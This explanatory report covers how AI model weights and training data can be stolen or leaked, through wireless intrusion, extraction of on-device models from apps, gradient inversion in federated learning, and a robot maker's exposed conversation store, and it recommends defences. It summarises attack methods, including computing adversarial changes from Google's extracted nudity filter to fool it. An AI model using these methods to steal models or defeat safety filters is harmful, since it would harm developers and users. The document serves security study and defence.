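None of these cases involved model weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of weights by any route up to December 2025. The laboratory demonstration with a sabotaged Wi-Fi chip is the closest thing to a theft of weights by radio.

The Washington intrusion is the most relevant real case because it shows that a state will use Wi-Fi to get into a network it cannot enter over the internet. At an AI developer, the spies would need the radio only to get into the office network. They would then have to reach the machines that hold the weights and send out a very large file, which separate networks and egress limits could still prevent.

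### Protecting phones, laptops and robots

Official advice on wireless devices is mostly simple. The NSA's 2021 guidance for people working in public places recommends avoiding public Wi-Fi, using a personal hotspot instead where possible, and turning off Wi-Fi and Bluetooth when they are not needed. NIST's guide to Bluetooth also recommends turning Bluetooth off when it is not in use, and pairing devices away from public places. NIST's 2012 guidance on Wi-Fi recommends that organisations decide which devices may use wired and wireless connections at the same time, and enforce that decision. If the organisations near the Washington target had done this, the spies might not have found a computer they could use.

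| Measure | What it would have helped against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt updates | KRACK, both headphone flaws, the Unitree flaw | Products whose maker issues no update |
| Turning off unused radios | Headphone and robot takeovers | Devices that need the radio to work |
| Certificate-based Wi-Fi | The guessed passwords in Washington | A laptop the attacker already controls |
| Encrypted tunnel (VPN) | Interception on shared Wi-Fi | Microphones and the device itself |
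| Wired headphones | The Airoha and Fast Pair flaws | The phone's own radios |

Turning off Bluetooth on a phone does not protect headphones that are still switched on, since the attacker connects to the headphones directly. ERNW recommends wired headphones for people at high risk. It also suggests that everyone delete old pairings from their phones, because each pairing has a link key that someone could steal from a forgotten accessory.

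If a laptop uses a VPN run by the employer, an attacker on a Wi-Fi network like the ones Zhou and colleagues tested would intercept only encrypted data, even when the laptop visits internal sites that lack their own encryption. The VPN software must connect before any other program does and block traffic if the tunnel fails, or some data will go out unprotected. The VPN server also becomes a valuable target, so it needs prompt updates and a login that requires more than a password.

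Employers can apply most of these measures with device management software, which installs updates, sets radio options and remotely erases lost laptops. They can then refuse access to out-of-date phones and laptops. Most management systems cannot control headphones or household robots, but a developer can keep such devices off its internal Wi-Fi and out of rooms where staff discuss research. The red zones in the SL5 draft ban all wireless devices, but employees still carry phones home and talk about their work elsewhere.

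Model weights are safest when they are not stored on laptops. Over Wi-Fi at 500 Mbit/s, an intruder could copy an 18 GB model from a laptop in about five minutes, probably before anyone noticed. Keeping the model in the data centre and displaying its results on the laptop fits well with RAND's SL3 restriction on copying. An intruder who took over the laptop could still use the employee's session, so the data centre should require a physical security key at login and again before anyone can copy the weights.

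## What can be taken from models and training data on user devices?

When a model runs on a phone, the phone's owner is the person best placed to copy it. Owners can inspect the files, install any software they like and keep trying for months, with no guard or egress limit to stop them. Fixing flaws in the phone's radios protects the owner from strangers, but it does not stop the owner from copying the developer's model. Devices also send their makers training updates, recordings and logs that can reveal a lot about the people who use them.

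### How a model gets onto a device

Many developers put the model inside the app, so users download both together from the app store. Others have the app fetch the model later, which keeps the app small and lets them replace the model without updating the app. A car or robot usually gets its models with the rest of its software, at the factory or in an update.

A thief can copy the model while it is being downloaded to the device, or later from the device's storage or memory. Encrypting the download keeps out eavesdroppers, but the device's owner still receives the file. Encrypting the stored file also helps, but the device has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The decrypted weights are usually held in ordinary memory, where someone with full control of the operating system can read them.

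### How many apps protect their models

The best-known survey, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun et al., 2020), collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained machine-learning models. Of these, 602 apps (41%) did not encrypt their models, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy them. Protection was least common on Google Play, where 26% of apps with models protected them, compared with 66% in the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

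The researchers then tried to copy encrypted models from memory, using common tools on their own phones. They selected 82 apps, got the model to run in 29 and extracted it from 18. That is 62% of the 29, although the paper gives 66%. One developer had encrypted its models twice, but the researchers still found them unencrypted in memory. Many developers license models from the same few suppliers, so the extracted models also appeared in other apps, 347 in total. The 62% may not be typical, because the researchers favoured popular models and could not test apps that required, for example, a local bank account.

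More recent figures suggest the problem persists. The 2026 review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Searching the app packages yielded 49% of all models and 34% of the distinct ones. The review also covers DeMistify, a tool that finds a model inside an app and reuses it together with the app's own code. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83%. These percentages measure different things from Sun and colleagues' figures, so they do not show whether protection has improved.

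Copying a model from memory is harder than the early results implied. According to the same review, methods that work in a laboratory often fail on real apps. *THEMIS* (2025) describes two reasons: some developers write their own decryption routines, which the standard tools miss, and some extracted models lack the information needed to prepare their inputs. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences on phones, calls model theft "far from trivial" for similar reasons. However, these obstacles mostly delay the thief, and one person who overcomes them can share the model with everyone else.

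### Encrypted files and keys in hardware

A developer who encrypts a model also has to protect the key. Most phones have a protected area in the main processor, called a trusted execution environment, which the operating system cannot read. Some also have a secure element, a separate processor that resists tampering. Both can use a key without revealing it to the rest of the phone.

Many apps do not use this hardware. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2026) analysed 490,119 Android apps. Of those that reported collecting sensitive data, 56% did not use the protected hardware at all, and only 5% referred to the secure element. The study covers keys of every kind, so it does not show how many developers protect their model keys this way.

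The secure element is also slow. On Google's Pixel 8, it took about three seconds to encrypt one megabyte. At that rate, decrypting an 8 GB model would take more than six hours. The secure element can instead unlock a second key, which the main processor uses to decrypt the model quickly, but this puts both the second key and the weights in ordinary memory.

Blessing and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the operating system cannot extract a key from the hardware but can still make the hardware use it. Hardware keys therefore mainly stop someone from copying the encrypted file and opening it on another device. For this to work well, each device needs its own key, because a shared key extracted from one device would open the model on all of them, much as Unitree's shared Bluetooth keys exposed all its robots.

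Some developers also disguise the model's structure. Huang and colleagues describe DynaMO, which links parts of a model so that their weights are correct only when they run together. With DynaMO, an extraction tool could recover 53% of the weights instead of 99%, but the app needed 28% more memory. The phone must still calculate the right answer, so a patient attacker can watch the calculation and work backwards to the weights.

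### Running the model in a protected area

A stronger defence is to decrypt the weights only inside the protected area and run the whole model there. But designers built these areas for small tasks such as checking a fingerprint. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 8 GB of memory at one byte per parameter, a large share of a phone's total. The protected area also cannot normally use the phone's AI accelerator.

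Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TZ-LLM*, measured the effect on a model of this size. A simple version added 11.6 seconds to start-up, and the main processor then needed 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt. Their improved system loads and decrypts later parts of the model while earlier parts are running. It also lets the protected area use the accelerator when the model needs it. Across several models, the first token took 5–28% longer on average than without protection, and later tokens came 1–5% more slowly.

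Those delays are small enough for everyday use, but Wang and colleagues tested the system on a development board, not a commercial phone. They also excluded side channels and physical attacks on memory, because the protected area they used does not encrypt its memory. This gap matters when the thief owns the phone and can take it apart.

To reduce overhead, many researchers have tried having the protected area do only the light calculations. The protected area disguises the weights and sends them to the ordinary accelerator, which does the heavy multiplication. It then removes the effect of the disguise from the result. Typical disguises shuffle or rescale the columns of a weight table, or add numbers that the protected area can later subtract.

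Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, broke five published versions of this scheme and a combination of their techniques. The attack works because developers often start from a public model and change it only slightly for their own task. Each disguised column of weights still largely resembles a column in the public model, so the attacker can match the two. The attacker then repairs the remaining errors by training on at most 1% as much data as the developer used. Zhou and colleagues tested four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on classification tasks.

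| What the attacker has | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The disguised weights, used as they are | About 40% |
| The public model and a little training data | 62.5% |
| A copy made with the attack | About 90% |
| The original weights | 91% |

NNSplitter, one of the schemes, hides only 0.002% of a model's weights, and accuracy falls to 10% without them, according to Huang and colleagues. But that drop is a weak test of protection, because an attacker does not have to use the damaged model as it is. Zhou and colleagues made copies of models protected this way that averaged 90.5% accuracy.

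Zhou and colleagues also designed a new disguise that mixes columns together. It reduced the copies' average accuracy to 62%, no better than starting from the public model alone. They tested it only against their existing attack, without adapting that attack to the new disguise, and they do not claim that it is secure in general. For now, it is safer to run the whole model in the protected area if the device has the capacity.

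### Which models are worth protecting

Many AI models on phones don't need to be kept secret. *FlexServe* (2026) lists Llama, Phi-4, Qwen3 and Gemma among the small models that developers put on phones, and anyone can download these four. Encrypting an unchanged copy would only waste time and battery power.

The valuable part of a model is usually what a developer adds, such as fine-tuning on private financial records. Commercial models for narrow tasks can also be worth stealing. Sun and colleagues found that a licence for one supplier's face-recognition software cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year.

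Models used for security also need protection, whatever their commercial value, because a thief can study a copy to learn how to fool them. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) examined a Google service that recognises nudity in pictures so that the Messages app can blur them. They found the model unencrypted among the service's downloaded files and used it to calculate tiny changes that would make the filter misjudge a picture.

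The same technique could defeat more serious checks. In Sun and colleagues' survey, 872 apps had models to confirm that a live person was in front of the camera, and one such model appeared in 81 apps. Banks and lenders use these checks to stop impostors. They would be safer if they repeated the check on their own servers with a model that customers cannot copy, although customers would then have to upload the video.

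The protected area can also benefit the phone's owner. An assistant may read messages and whatever is on the screen, and *FlexServe* points out that an attacker who takes over the operating system can steal this information as well as the weights. A developer might therefore reasonably protect an assistant even if its model is entirely public.

If protection fails, a watermark may help the developer prove ownership. THEMIS can add one to a finished phone model, and Huang and colleagues report that it worked on 327 of 403 apps. When the developer lacked labelled data, watermarking reduced the model's accuracy by up to 12.8%. A thief may be able to hide the mark by converting the model to another format or altering its answers before users see them.

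### What a training update can reveal

Federated learning lets a company learn from data on its customers' phones without collecting the data. The company's server sends the current model to many phones, and each phone trains it on its own data and returns the resulting changes. The server averages these changes to improve the model, then repeats the process.

The original data stay on the phones, but an update can still reveal them. Take a model with one layer and one output that estimates a health score from a person's age and blood pressure:

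estimate = weight₁ × age + weight₂ × blood pressure + constant

Suppose the person is 52, has a blood pressure of 140 and has a true score of 8, but the model estimates 10. The error is 2. A common training rule uses the error to calculate a gradient, which determines how much each number in the model should change:

gradient for a weight = error × the input it multiplies

gradient for the constant = error

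The phone therefore sends 104 for age, 280 for blood pressure and 2 for the constant. The server divides the first two numbers by the third and gets 52 and 140, the person's exact age and blood pressure. It can also run the model on these inputs and subtract the error from its output to find the true score.

Phones usually combine several examples, called a batch, before updating the model. Suppose the batch also includes a 30-year-old with a blood pressure of 120 and an error of −1. The combined gradients are 74, 160 and 1. Dividing the first two by the third now gives an age of 74 and a blood pressure of 160, which belong to neither person.

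Real layers have many outputs, and each mixes the examples differently, which gives an attacker more equations. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) notes that an attacker can usually also work out the number of examples from the gradient if no noise has been added. Overestimating this number did not necessarily prevent the reconstruction.

### When reconstruction works

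Recent tests disagree about the danger, partly because they use different methods. One method starts with a random picture and adjusts it until it would produce the update the attacker observed. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) found that larger batches, sharper pictures, more complicated networks and better-trained models made this harder, and that sharpness mattered more than batch size.

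*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that the attacks it tested mostly failed. The researchers tuned each attack and chose the pictures easiest to reconstruct, so their results are fairly strong evidence that these attacks rarely work in realistic conditions.

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) had more success with image models that users fine-tune by changing only a small part of the weights. At a batch size of four, an improved attack raised the similarity between the reconstructed and original pictures from 0.13 to 0.63, where 1 means identical. The improvement was smaller at batch sizes of 16 and 32.

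Another method solves for the inputs exactly, as in the one-layer example. Earlier attacks of this kind recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled the model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, borrowed an idea from error-correcting codes. Once a receiver recovers one piece of a coded message, it can subtract that piece from the remaining mixtures, which makes other pieces easier to recover. From a single update by an honestly trained network, they recovered 94–100% of the pictures in batches of up to 128. They recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred when they could manipulate the model.

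This result makes it unsafe to rely on batch size alone for privacy. However, it applies to updates from a single training step, and phones often take several steps before sending an update, which mixes the examples further. Most of these tests used pictures, so they are weaker evidence about typed messages.

Some people are more exposed than others. *CENSOR* (2025) points out that a phone may have only one or a few training examples and may join while the model is still poorly trained. A company could reduce this risk by excluding phones with very little data, but the model would then learn less about people who rarely use the app.

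### Hiding one phone among many

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing the individual updates. In the simplest version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the two people in the example had separate phones, their gradients for age would be 104 and −30. With a secret number of 700, the phones would send 804 and −730. The sum is still 74, but neither message reveals the original value. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so the masked values look completely random.

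The main drawback is the need for coordination. In a group of 1,000 phones, each would need to share a secret with each of the other 999, unless the designers let it pair with a smaller set. If a phone loses its connection halfway through, its random numbers no longer cancel out, so the other phones need a way to remove them. The server also cannot inspect individual updates for errors or sabotage.

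The protection secure aggregation offers depends on how well the group hides each person's contribution. If ten phones each contribute a single-step update computed from ten pictures, the sum resembles an update from a batch of 100 pictures, which Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack can handle. A dishonest server could also fill the group with fake phones, then subtract their known updates to isolate the one real person's update.

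Adding random noise gives protection that does not depend on hiding the separate updates. Each phone first limits the size of its update so that no person has too much influence. The noise must then be large enough to hide whether any one person took part, a guarantee known as differential privacy. The noise makes the model less accurate, by an amount that depends on the number of phones and on who adds the noise.

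Suppose the guarantee requires noise with a typical size of 100, and 1,000 phones take part. If a trusted server adds the noise once to the sum, the average is off by only about 0.1. If every phone adds that much noise, the errors partly cancel, but the average is still off by about 3.2. With secure aggregation, each phone can add noise of only about 3.2, and the sum still contains the required 100. The server never sees an unprotected update, and the average is again off by only about 0.1. With ten phones instead of 1,000, it would be off by about 10. Strong privacy therefore reduces accuracy much less for a popular app than for a small one.

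### Conversations stored by the maker

Federated learning at least avoids collecting the original data, whereas many AI products send recordings or written conversations to the maker's servers, where one mistake can expose every customer's data.

TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes an investigation by The Verge, reported in October, which found that the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations. They came from what appeared to be all 68,000 active Eiliko robots, an average of about 190 per robot. According to TechSpot, an attacker could also have taken over the robots remotely. If each conversation took up 10 kB, they would total 130 GB, which a 100 Mbit/s home connection could download in under three hours.

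Phone apps that come with toys can add to the problem. Amir (2026) reported in *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* that such apps were collecting personal data and might have more permissions than they should. A toy's app should not ask for a child's location or contacts unless a feature needs them, because data that a company never collects cannot leak from its servers.

Whenever an account requests a robot's conversations, the server should check that the account belongs to the robot's owner. Properly enforced, this check would keep one account from reading the whole fleet's conversations. The server should apply the same check to commands, and each robot should have its own key.

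Other measures limit the damage if that check fails. If each account were limited to one conversation per second, downloading 13 million would take five months, giving the maker time to notice. This works only if an attacker cannot easily create thousands of accounts. Deleting conversations after a few days would leave far fewer to steal, or the server could keep nothing after it answers, as Apple's Private Cloud Compute does. The maker would then lose records that it might want for improving the product or investigating complaints.

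A toy could also run a small public model on its own chip and send no conversations. The maker would have no secret weights to lose, and a thief would have to attack each toy separately. But the toy would need a more expensive chip, and its answers would probably be worse than those of a large model in a data centre.
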